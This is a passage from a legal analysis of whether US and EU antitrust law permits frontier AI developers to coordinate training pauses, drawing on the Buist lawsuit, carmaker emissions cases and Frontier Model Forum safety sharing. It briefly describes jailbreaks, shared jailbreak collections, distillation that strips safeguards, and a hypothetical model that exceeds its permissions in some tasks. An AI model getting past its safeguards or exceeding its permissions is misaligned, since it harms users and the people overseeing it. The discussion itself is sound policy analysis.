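*Buist* currently has announcements, like the first of those September cases, but lacks parallel conduct, like the second. Lehane's remark is therefore probably the most useful item in the complaint, because he described something three of the companies were already doing. If their working group only compared tests and incident reports, it was probably sharing safety information, but the plaintiffs have a much better case if its members discussed when each company would start its next training run. The plaintiffs can demand the group's records if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. SpaceXAI has the best chance of escaping on this point, since Lehane did not name it.

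The plaintiffs also rely heavily on Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver and Altman's reply, two days later, that OpenAI would not wait for one. They treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

The request is weak evidence of an illegal agreement. A careful company asks before it acts, and a court that treated asking as an admission of guilt would discourage companies from doing so. Going ahead without an answer looks worse, but Altman's wording was narrower than the plaintiffs suggest. After welcoming consistent federal safety requirements, he wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That work could easily mean audits and evaluators, which need no exemption.

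None of this would help A, B and C. They want a promise that each can rely on and an evaluator to check that it is kept, so they would almost certainly have a signed document. The companies could win *Buist* on the ground that they never agreed on anything, but A, B and C would still not know whether their own agreement was legal.

### Per se rule or rule of reason?

Once a court finds an agreement, it has to decide how closely to examine it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors as illegal per se, because such limits are so likely to harm competition. Felstead regards per se treatment as a serious danger for a coordinated pause, which is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If the per se rule applied, A, B and C could not defend themselves with evidence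 about the dangers of the models. The trial would be about whether they agreed and how much their customers lost.

The same decision also helps the defence. It concerned a college sports association's limits on televised football, which restricted both price and output. The Court still did not apply the per se rule, because sports teams must agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to have a product to sell. It examined the limits under the rule of reason instead, and struck them down anyway. A, B and C could argue that frontier AI likewise needs some common rules for anyone to sell it safely. But each of them can build and sell a model without the other two, whereas a football team cannot play a match without an opponent.

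They could also point out that judges are reluctant to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience of, and no court has considered a cap on training computation. The subscribers would reply that courts have plenty of experience with output limits, whatever the product. But it is disputed whether the cap is an output limit, since A, B and C would continue to sell subscriptions to everybody who wanted one, and only their new models would arrive later. The subscribers call that delay a restraint on both output and quality. The nearest precedents are probably the cases against carmakers that agreed to limit cleaner technology.

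Under the rule of reason, the subscribers would have to prove more, starting with substantial harm to competition in some market. That usually means defining the market and showing that the members have power in it. A, B and C would then have to identify a way the limit benefits competition. If they did, the subscribers could answer that a less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit, and the court would weigh the harm against any benefit that remained.

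Developers D and E, who have not signed, matter at the first of these stages. Suppose A, B and C serve half of all paying users, and D and E have models just as good. Customers who dislike the delay can switch, so the limit does little harm to competition, but it also does little for safety because D and E go on training. If A, B and C serve 95 per cent of users and D and E are far behind, the limit might delay a dangerous model by months, but customers have no comparable model to switch to. The members' legal position therefore tends to get worse as their limit becomes more effective.

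### Can safety be a justification?

The Supreme Court has twice refused to accept a public benefit as an excuse for competitors who stopped competing. Both decisions are bad for A, B and C.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethical rule that prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them, which kept them from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. This was a sensible worry, but the Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that judges could not reopen the question for one industry. Under the rule of reason, they could consider only how an agreement affected competition.

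The Court added that competition improves every part of a bargain, including its safety, because buyers can choose between offers. This reasoning works reasonably well for a client who wants a sound building, but much less well when the danger falls on strangers. A company that buys the fastest hacking model gets the benefit, while other people bear most of the risk. Felstead thinks a court might treat an AI pause more leniently for this reason, especially if a failed evaluation triggered the pause and somebody monitored it. But unsafe bridges also endanger strangers, and the engineers still lost. A lower court would need to explain why a much larger danger of a similar kind changes the rule, and it might prefer to leave that decision to Congress or the Supreme Court.

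*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned a more sympathetic group. Lawyers in Washington, D.C. who defended poor people accused of crimes were earning $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In 1983 about a hundred of them agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more. The courts soon faced a crisis, and the city raised the rate to $35. The lawyers argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation, and that their boycott was a form of political protest. The Supreme Court did not dispute that the old rates were too low, but it held the boycott illegal per se because the lawyers were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services until they received a higher price.

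The Court distinguished between asking the government for something and imposing it in the meantime. The lawyers could lobby the city together for higher fees, but they could not jointly stop work until they got them. The *Buist* plaintiffs make the same distinction when they accept the companies' right to seek regulation. By this reasoning, A, B and C may jointly ask Congress for a legal cap on training, even one that benefits them commercially. They may not agree among themselves to adopt the cap while Congress considers it, which is roughly what Amodei wanted companies to do.

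The two cases differ in some ways from a coordinated limit. The trial lawyers wanted more money for themselves, while A, B and C might expect to lose money. The 1978 decision also left room for ethical rules that help competition work. If A, B and C published results from a common safety test, customers could compare models more easily, and a court could count that as a benefit to competition. That argument would be much harder to make for their promise not to train.

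### The case for the defence

The antitrust lawyer David Lawrence tries to avoid this problem by arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the limit is ancillary. If he is right, A, B and C can argue that the limit gives customers more of what competition is supposed to give them, so they do not need to ask a court to prefer safety to competition.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument about output. Suppose A, B and C together release 12 models a year, or 60 over five years. If one of those models causes a disaster at the end of the first year, governments shut the industry down and customers lose the remaining 48 models. If the probability of this is *p*, the expected number of models without a limit is 60 − 48*p*.

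Suppose the three agree to a single two-month delay that removes the risk entirely but reduces output by two models, so customers get 58. The delay increases expected output if 60 − 48*p* is less than 58, that is, if *p* is above about 4 per cent. A permanent cut from 12 models a year to 9 would leave customers with 45, so it would increase expected output only if *p* were above 31 per cent.

Lawrence's argument is therefore much stronger for a short delay aimed at a specific danger than for a general slowdown. It also depends on D and E, since a disaster at either company could close the whole industry whatever A, B and C had promised. The argument also requires an estimate of *p*, about which experts disagree enormously, and a judge would be reluctant to excuse a cartel based on a guess. Still, the argument is about output, the sort of benefit a court can consider under *Professional Engineers*.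 I would not call the defence hopeless if the danger were well documented, as it might be after a model had failed a test.

The limit can be ancillary only if it serves a legitimate joint activity. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that American courts condemn agreements to coordinate purchase prices when they are naked and unconnected to any legitimate collaboration, but that a restriction may be appropriate within a joint venture that develops something new. A, B and C could set up a joint testing programme. Suppose testing takes two months, and A fears that B and C will overtake it in that time. A will then keep its best model out of the programme, and so will the others. If all three promise to hold back while any of them is being tested, they can all take part without fear of being overtaken. On this view the promise makes the programme possible, much as the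 baker's promise not to open across the street lets her sell her shop.

This is a good argument, but the developers have made it harder to use. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, has drawn attention to how they framed their plan. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", a sentence that the plaintiffs quote. If slowing down is the purpose and testing is a way to use the time, then the restriction is the main agreement and does not serve a larger one. A court would consider what the companies did as well as what they called it, and Amodei also described pacing as continued training with enough time for safety work. But plaintiffs will repeat the word "slow" to a jury as often as they can. A, B and C would be wise to design the testing programme first and then restrict only what the tests require.

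Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former antitrust official at the Justice Department, raises the problem that competition law protects rivalry over quality as well as price. If three restaurants agreed to stop improving their food, their customers would be worse off even if prices stayed the same. Lawrence's calculation counts models, but customers care how capable each model is, and the limit exists to hold capability back. A, B and C could reply that safety is part of quality too. *Professional Engineers* makes that reply difficult, because the Court expected customers to make such choices themselves.

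I think the defence could succeed for a short pause triggered by test results within a real joint programme, provided the court applied the rule of reason. It would probably fail for a general cap on the pace of development. Even for the short pause, the developers would have to show why a milder arrangement, such as sharing test results and each deciding alone how to respond, was not enough. They would argue that no developer would risk stopping alone, and they would need evidence of this from their own records.

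### Have subscribers lost anything?

A private plaintiff must also prove the kind of injury that competition law exists to prevent. The subscribers' price has not risen, but they say they are getting less for it, because a subscription includes ongoing improvements and those will now come more slowly. According to Levine, the plaintiffs call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

Suppose a customer of A pays $20 a month. Without the limit, A would have released a better model in January at the same price, but the limit delays it until March. If an economist estimates that the old model would have been worth only $16 a month once the better one was on sale, the customer has overpaid by $4 a month for two months, or $8. The court would triple that to $24. For a class of ten million such customers, damages would be $240 million.

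The idea is economically sound, but the $16 is very hard to prove. Nobody knows exactly how good the January model would have been, or whether it would have been ready in January. If A would have delayed on its own after a failed test, the agreement cost her nothing. The *Buist* plaintiffs face this problem with Anthropic's six-week delay, which the company announced as its own decision. They would have to show that Anthropic would have moved faster without the alleged agreement.

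A ruling four days after the Buist plaintiffs filed shows how such a claim can fail. The State of Michigan had sued four energy companies and the American Petroleum Institute, alleging that they had conspired since the late 1970s to hold back renewable energy and electric cars. A&O Shearman's *Michigan Court Dismisses Energy Antitrust Suit For Lack Of Standing* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that higher energy bills could count as an antitrust injury. He or she still dismissed the case, because too many other things had affected energy prices in the meantime and any calculation of damages would be speculative.

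The AI subscribers are in a better position than the Michigan plaintiffs in two respects. The agreement they allege is only months old, so there are fewer intervening causes to disentangle. They also bought directly from the companies they are suing, and the Michigan judge said that direct customers would have been better placed to bring the case. However, they have to put a value on models that do not exist, whereas the Michigan plaintiffs could point to a price.

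The subscribers also sued very early. They concede that development takes months and that the alleged slowdown had not yet affected any product on sale. This seriously weakens their claim for damages, at least until they can identify a delayed model. It matters less for the injunction, because the Clayton Act lets a court prevent a threatened loss. A court could conceivably prohibit the agreement without awarding any damages. That might be worse for A, B and C than damages, which they could budget for, because they would have to give up the limit.

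### Which designs are safer

In a June article written before Amodei's proposal and the lawsuit, Felstead asks whether laboratories may lawfully agree to pause. He answers that the legal risk depends on how much the companies promise one another. He works through the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities leads to a pause.

He considers a voluntary pause the safest option for companies acting without a legal mandate, because it involves no agreement for a court to condemn. A formal agreement between developers is the riskiest option, because a court could treat it as a naked output restriction and apply the per se rule.

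In the single-auditor version, A, B and C would each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test their models and decide when to call a pause. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement, though not safe. If A's model fails and B also has to stop work, B's customers lose a product because of something that happened at A. A court could well conclude that the three had made a single agreement and hired the auditor to run it. *Interstate Circuit* supports that conclusion, since the distributors in that case also dealt with the same outsider and each knew that the others had received the same request.

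A, B and C could reduce the risk by narrowing the trigger. The auditor might stop the model that failed, and another developer's model only if it had shown the same dangerous capability. B would then be pausing because of its own model's behaviour, which is easier to defend as a safety measure. The developers could also give each pause a fixed end date and let any member leave at short notice. Each of these changes weakens the limit, and the right to leave may defeat its purpose, because A agreed to wait only if B and C did too.

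## Two cases against carmakers that agreed to limit cleaner technology

American and European authorities have each brought a case against carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls while still selling cars, much as developers A, B and C would still sell their existing models. Neither case concerned car prices, and in both the companies had begun by cooperating on something the public wanted.

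### The American carmakers' joint programme

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars contributed to air pollution, and the American carmakers worked on the problem together through their trade association. In July 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. The public stood to benefit, because a device that one company invented could soon be on every company's cars. The federal government encouraged the carmakers to work together, according to TIME's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*.

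The agreement also removed much of the reason to invent. If Ford developed a better device and General Motors could fit it too, Ford would have paid for the research without getting ahead of its main rival. General Motors would lose little by waiting for Ford to do the work.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from others.

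The main example was the "blow-by" device, which feeds unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the customer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all their cars from the 1963 models onwards, but the Justice Department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. Fifteen states made this charge in more detail in State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), alleging that at least some manufacturers had been willing to fit the device nationally on their 1962 models if the industry had not agreed otherwise. A second agreement allegedly delayed an improvement that California's regulator had indicated it would make compulsory.

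The states also alleged that the companies agreed to appraise outside inventors' patents jointly, and to insist that if one of them got a licence, the others could have one on equally good terms. An inventor can usually get a high price by offering one manufacturer a lead over the rest. Under this arrangement, a licence would not give any manufacturer a lead over the others, so none had much reason to pay a high price for it.

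Executives claimed that it was "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The Justice Department alleged that this was a lie, and that the companies eventually fitted the controls only because firms outside the industry had developed similar ones.

### What no court decided

The carmakers denied all the charges. Chrysler said that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. The companies had some evidence on their side, including a commendation for their contributions to California's emissions programme, which they reprinted in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971).

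No court weighed this evidence against the government's. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, although a Justice Department memo had recommended criminal prosecution, according to Care for Crash Victims' *1970s polution control efforts*, a list of documents on the affair. The government and the companies then spent eight months negotiating a settlement, which a federal court approved in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). The companies paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

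Several states and cities tried to block the settlement because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them claim treble damages. Under the Clayton Act, later plaintiffs can use such a judgment as evidence, but not a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court turns into an order. The states and cities asked for an admission of liability as an alternative. The companies said they would not settle on those terms, and the judge approved the decree without the admission.

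Twenty-two states, with some cities and counties, later sued to make the carmakers fit pollution controls, free or at a reduced price, to every car still on the road that they had built without effective ones. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused, again without deciding whether there had been a conspiracy. It held that a private plaintiff could get such an order only if the order served competition, and the states had conceded that the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy" on pollution controls.

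The 1969 case is therefore a weak precedent. No court found that the companies had agreed to a delay, or decided whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applied. Fowler (1971), in *Sherman Act*, argued for the per se rule. He reasoned that price-fixing at least lets customers have the product, so an agreement that keeps a product from them, or even prevents research on it, should be worse. He expected the carmakers to reply that technical and economic obstacles had caused the delay. That defence might have succeeded, since a device that works in a laboratory may fail after 50,000 miles on the road, but the companies never had to prove it.

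The federal government encouraged the carmakers to cooperate and then sued them over how they did it. A supportive letter from state lawmakers, or a voluntary accord with the president, would not protect AI developers A, B and C from a similar change of attitude.

### What the settlement prohibited

The decree was meant to stop the delays without stopping joint research. The original 1969 version prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the summary published with *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981). By 1981, the Justice Department had agreed with the companies not to renew these restrictions. The court set that agreement aside because the law required the Department to explain the change publicly and ask for comments, and it had done neither.

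The replacement, the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), was looser but more precise. It prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay installing pollution controls or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install them. They could do joint research if it was otherwise lawful, and could make joint statements to regulators, but could not agree to withhold individual statements. A company that agreed with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about research generally had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. The companies also had to license their older shared patents to anyone who asked, without charging royalties of their own.

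The rule on individual statements matters because a regulator has to rely largely on the companies it regulates to judge whether a standard is feasible. If Ford says that a device will be ready in two years and General Motors says five, the regulator can ask General Motors why it needs longer. If both have agreed to say five, the regulator may well set the later date. AI developers that jointly advised Congress on safety tests could mislead it in the same way, even if each of their engineers was honest.

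### The European diesel case

The European carmakers also began with legitimate technical work. Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche held regular meetings about selective catalytic reduction, which cleans diesel exhaust. The system injects AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The driver has to refill the AdBlue tank, and a car that cleans its exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue.

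The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Together, these terms limit how clean a car can be. For example, a 16-litre tank that must last 16,000 kilometres allows one litre per 1,000 kilometres. Suppose this is enough to meet the legal limit on emissions, but cleaning the exhaust much better takes 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres. The cleaner car would need a 24-litre tank or a refill after less than 11,000 kilometres. Companies that keep to the agreed tank size and range have therefore also agreed not to sell the cleaner car, even if they never discussed emissions.

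The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided in July 2021 that the companies had broken Article 101 from June 2009 to October 2014 (*Case AT.40178*, 2021). Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that the companies had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required and had colluded to limit its use (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021).

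Article 101 expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, so the Commission did not need to find that anyone had fixed a price. The companies could have competed on cleaning performance above the legal minimum, as they compete on comfort or fuel consumption. Once each knew what the others planned, none had to worry that a rival would advertise a much cleaner car. This was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for restricting technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

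The Commission fined the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. It did not fine Daimler, because Daimler had revealed the cartel. Sparing the company that reports a secret agreement gives every member a reason to report it first. If A, B and C published their agreement, they would have nothing to reveal, but they would still need to be careful about what their staff said to one another in technical meetings.

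All five companies acknowledged their part and settled, so the decision is better evidence of how the Commission interprets Article 101 than of how the EU's courts would. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*, and BMW attributed the discount to the unusual nature of the case. AI developers are unlikely to get the same discount, because the legal theory is no longer new.

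BMW said that it had consistently built tanks much larger than agreed and fitted two in most of its cars. According to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the Commission recognised this in its decision. The Commission still fined BMW. Similarly, A could be liable for agreeing to a cap on training even if it later exceeded it.

Some of the cooperation was lawful, including, according to carsales, work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue, quality standards for the fluid, and software for controlling the dose. A standard filler neck lets drivers refill at any suitable pump, but each company can still fit as large a tank as it likes. The Commission also dropped its wider charges, which included delaying filters for petrol engines, according to Auto Express' *EU accuses BMW, Daimler and VW of emissions collusion*.

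### How technical cooperation became a restraint

The companies in both cases had good reasons to meet, and their engineers probably solved real problems. But pollution controls cost money, and they mostly benefit people other than the buyer. A carmaker might still fit better controls because it fears that a rival will do so first, or that a regulator will notice the rival's success and make everyone catch up. Regular meetings can remove that fear. If each company learns that the others plan to do only what the law requires, it can safely do the same.

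A safety forum for AI developers could develop in the same way. Suppose engineers from A, B and C meet every month to compare methods of testing models for dangerous behaviour. A is considering three months of tests for its next model, but learns that B and C each plan only one. Although nobody proposes a limit, A's managers decide that one month is normal for the industry, and the public gets less testing than if the three had never met. If the three then agree that one month is enough, their agreement resembles the one about AdBlue tanks, because it limits safety by limiting something safety requires.

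The forum could avoid much of this danger if its members shared methods and results but kept their plans to themselves. But a coordinated limit requires them to share some plans. Developer A cannot rely on developer B's promise to delay a training run without knowing roughly when B would otherwise have started. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could hold that information instead of developer A.

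### Holding back a hazard or a safeguard

The carmakers held back a safeguard. Their agreement to delay the blow-by device, for example, saved each customer a few dollars but left everyone else with dirtier air. AI developers instead propose to hold back the product that creates the hazard. This is closer to carmakers agreeing not to sell cars that can exceed 200 kilometres an hour, which would disappoint some customers but reduce pedestrian deaths.

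This is a good reason for a regulator with the power to authorise agreements to be far more willing to approve a limit that reduces danger than one that preserves it. The difference also matters under Article 101(3), because avoiding a serious cyberattack is at least a plausible argument for an exemption, while preserving smog would have been a hopeless one.

However, the distinction helps much less in an American court. The first half of Fowler's argument applies to any agreement that keeps a product off the market, whether the product is a filter or a hacking model. He gave the public health value of pollution controls only as an additional reason for the per se rule. That reason does not apply to a limit on AI, so the limit looks better than the carmakers' conduct, but it is still an agreement to withhold a product. Under *Professional Engineers*, the developers could not defend it simply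 by showing that the public would be safer.

In some respects AI developers are in a worse legal position than the carmakers were. The states lost in 1976 partly because they wanted a remedy for pollution, which the Ninth Circuit said competition law was not meant to provide. An AI subscriber who complains of a delayed model has lost something as a customer, and competition law does address that kind of loss.

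### When a model is both more capable and safer

The distinction is also harder to apply when a new model goes wrong less often but does more damage when it does. Suppose that A's current model exceeds its permissions in 4 of every 1,000 tasks, and that its next model would do so in only 1 but is better at hacking, so each incident is more harmful. If each incident is twice as harmful, replacing the old model halves the total harm, and an agreement to delay the replacement holds back a safeguard. If each is ten times as harmful, the replacement raises total harm to two and a half times its previous level, so the agreement holds back a hazard. Total harm stays the same if each incident is four times as harmful. Nobody is likely to know how much more harmful the incidents would be before testing the model.

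The carmakers had a milder version of this problem. Burning fuel more completely reduces hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but makes nitrogen oxides harder to control, as the Environmental Protection Agency explained in a 1971 report that the General Motors appendix reprints. An engine change could therefore reduce one pollutant but worsen another. A company that delayed such a change might have been protecting the public or its profits, and could have given the same explanation either way.

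A cap on computation handles such mixed products poorly because it delays the model before anyone can measure its faults. A capability checkpoint avoids that problem. The members could also exempt safety research, as Anthropic did in its own waiting period, and improvements that make an existing model safer. Developers would then be tempted to describe ordinary research as safety research, so an outside evaluator would have to check their claims and would sometimes misjudge them.

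### When members agree on a minimum

A shared minimum safety standard seems to be the opposite of what the carmakers agreed to. If developers A, B and C agree not to release any model until it resists 95 per cent of attempts to misuse it, they are promising to be safer, and each can still aim for 99 per cent. The agreement can raise standards if one of them would otherwise have released a model that resists only 80 per cent. It also delays that model, so it is partly a coordinated limit, but the reason for the delay is easy to defend.

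The diesel case shows how a minimum can turn into a maximum. The law set a minimum standard for emissions, and the carmakers' offence was to avoid competing to exceed it. Suppose that reaching 95 per cent costs A $10 million, and that reaching 99 per cent costs another $20 million but would win customers from B and C. A might spend the money if it expected B and C to do so, or hoped to get ahead of them. It has much less reason to once all three have an understanding that 95 per cent is enough. The written rule would be the same in both situations, so a regulator would need to know what the members had said to one another about exceeding it.

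Restrictions on publicity would be a warning sign. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) found that carmakers had broken the law by agreeing not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the legal minimum. A carmaker gains less from building a greener car if it cannot advertise it, and an AI developer would likewise gain less from a better test result if it could not publish it. If A, B and C want their minimum to remain a minimum, they should write it as "at least 95 per cent", publish their individual scores, and leave each company free to tell customers and Congress that it can do better.

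## Safety cooperation under existing US law

Three of the four developers that subscribers are suing in *Buist* already exchange safety information under a written agreement that their lawyers helped draft. They have no exemption from competition law for this work, and current and former antitrust officials say they don't need one. The officials also say that existing law allows more cooperation on safety. It is much less clear that it allows an agreement to limit development.

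### What rival developers already share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The agreement also covers threats to the models, such as a group trying to steal one, and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

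The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the scope of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A company may use what it receives only for purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), such as strengthening its defences, designing safety tests, or training a model to correct a known safety fault. Suppose developer A discovers a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent. A can send the prompt to developers B and C without revealing its prices or product plans, and they can then check and fix their own models.

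The agreement does not cover prices, training schedules or release dates. Members come closest to sharing commercial secrets when they report a dangerous capability. If developer A reports that an unreleased model can break into a bank's network, developer B learns roughly how far A's research has got. B has promised to use the report only for safety, but its managers may find it hard to ignore when they plan their next model. B could reduce this risk by letting only its safety team read the report.

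By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum credits the exchange with making members' models safer but gives no figures that would let outsiders check this. It planned to extend the exchange to non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

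*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that companies working together directly can make binding commitments and exchange expertise hands-on, both of which are harder to arrange through an intermediary. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a modest version of this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. One of OpenAI's tests used questions designed to lead models to invent facts. Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but got more answers wrong. Customers can use findings like these to choose between products, so the exercise probably helped competition.

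The two companies tested only models that they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny if they had gone further. Others have repeated this suggestion, but it is a guess, and the companies may have wanted to protect their trade secrets instead. Tests on released models come too late for a capability checkpoint, which would require testing before release. But if B's staff tested A's next model, they would learn what A was about to sell and could probably guess when.

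The most recent information sharing concerns attempts to copy models. In adversarial distillation, someone sends a powerful model a huge number of questions, against its owner's terms of service, and trains another model on the answers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that the copy can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information through the Forum to detect such copying, but were unsure how much they could legally share.

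Developers have reason to be unsure how much they can legally share about customers who copy their models. If developer A catches a customer doing this, it can tell developers B and C what pattern of questions revealed the copying, much as a bank might warn other banks about a new kind of fraud. But if A also names the customer and all three agree to cut it off, they have jointly refused to deal with a potential competitor. American courts treat some such boycotts as illegal per se. The developers would be at less legal risk if each decided alone how to respond to A's warning. Copying also threatens their profits, which makes it harder to present the exchange purely as a safety measure.

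The Justice Department offered them little reassurance. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of its antitrust division, declined to comment on the exchange that month but said his division monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In June Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

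### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

Until December 2024, developers' lawyers could consult the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines were useful for joint research because the two agencies explained how they would weigh its benefits against its harms. The agencies also acknowledged that fear of the law could deter useful projects. The guidelines would have helped much less with a coordinated limit on development. Their safety zone for companies with less than 20 per cent of the market excluded agreements that were illegal per se or that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis, and a joint cap on training could easily have fallen into either category.

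When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, they objected that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes, and they issued no replacement. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who voted against the withdrawal, warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". Andrew Ferguson, who also dissented, later became the FTC's chairman, which gave Felstead some hope of new guidelines. But Ferguson has criticised the idea of an exemption for AI companies.

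The agencies invited comments on possible new guidelines from 23 February to 24 April 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours restraint in antitrust enforcement, asked them to restore the 20 per cent safety zone and add one of 25 per cent for joint research. Under its proposal, a research venture that outgrew its zone would keep its protection for two years. These changes would not help A, B and C if together they served half of all paying users.

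ICLE also proposed protecting exchanges of data regardless of the participants' market share. An independent third party would have to run the exchange and combine the data or remove the companies' names. Access would have to be open to other firms on equal terms, and the companies could not exchange current prices, output, capacity or business plans. This protection might cover a shared database of safety incidents, but it would not cover the information that A, B and C need to enforce a limit, because a company's training schedule is part of its business plan.

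Rules written for larger industries may also fit frontier AI badly. Until they withdrew the policy in 2023, the agencies protected certain health care surveys if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than 25 per cent. A, B and C could not meet these conditions, because there are only three of them and at least one would have to supply a third or more of the data. A jailbreak may also have done its damage by the time a rival hears about it three months later.

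In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) wants the agencies to say that they would not ordinarily challenge joint AI research, testing or safety standards. Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, now works at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute. He argues that overcautious enforcement is especially harmful when technology changes quickly, because nobody sees the products and safeguards that companies never develop. But he would not protect naked agreements on output, or a cartel that uses safety as a pretext. His proposal would therefore make it easier for A, B and C to adopt a common test, but not to promise that none of them will train until all three have passed it.

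### Where the cybersecurity model stops

Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division by September 2026, has suggested the 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as a starting point for AI. In it, the agencies distinguished technical data, such as the signatures of known attacks and methods of defence, from information on prices, output and costs. Learning how a new virus works helps a company protect its network, but doesn't help it fix prices with the company that warned it. In 2015, Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law.

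The same reasoning applies well to jailbreaks and less well to other things that AI developers might want to tell one another.

| What A tells B and C | How it could improve safety | What else B and C learn |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats A's safeguards | They can fix the same fault | Almost nothing about A's business |
| The pattern of questions someone used to copy A's model | They can detect the same copier | Little, unless A names the customer |
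| A's results in a safety test of an unreleased model | They can look for the same danger | How capable A's next product may be |
| The date of A's next training run | They can check that A is keeping a promise to wait | When A's next product is likely to appear |

The 2014 statement does not assure developers that they can lawfully exchange training dates, from which competitors can infer a great deal about future output. An evaluator could solve part of this problem by keeping the dates secret. But a limit also requires developers to promise to hold something back, and the 2014 statement concerned only information. Even if the agencies declared that A, B and C could share all their test results, A would still not know whether it could lawfully agree to wait for C.

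The agencies were still revising their collaboration guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Woodward said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Neither effort appears to have produced new guidance by December. On 17 November, antitrust experts consulted by the Chamber were still discussing guidance as something they would like to have.

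### Asking the Justice Department first

Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan without waiting for general guidance. A, B and C would have to write to the head of the antitrust division describing their proposed agreement before carrying it out, because the Department reviews only proposed conduct. The working group that OpenAI's policy chief described in September could therefore ask about its next project, but could not get a letter approving what it had already done.

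The companies must then disclose all the relevant facts and documents. For a joint testing programme, the Department would probably want to know what share of users each company serves, what information they would share, and what would happen when a model failed a test. It can also request more information and make its own enquiries. It might well telephone developers D and E, or large customers, to ask whether the programme would harm them.

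After its review, the Department can say that it does not presently intend to challenge the plan, warn that it might, or decline to take a position. It publishes the request and its answer. The supporting documents usually become public too, unless the companies show that disclosure would harm them. If the answer is favourable, A, B and C can go ahead on the terms they described, but the letter does not cover a cap on training that they later add to a testing programme.

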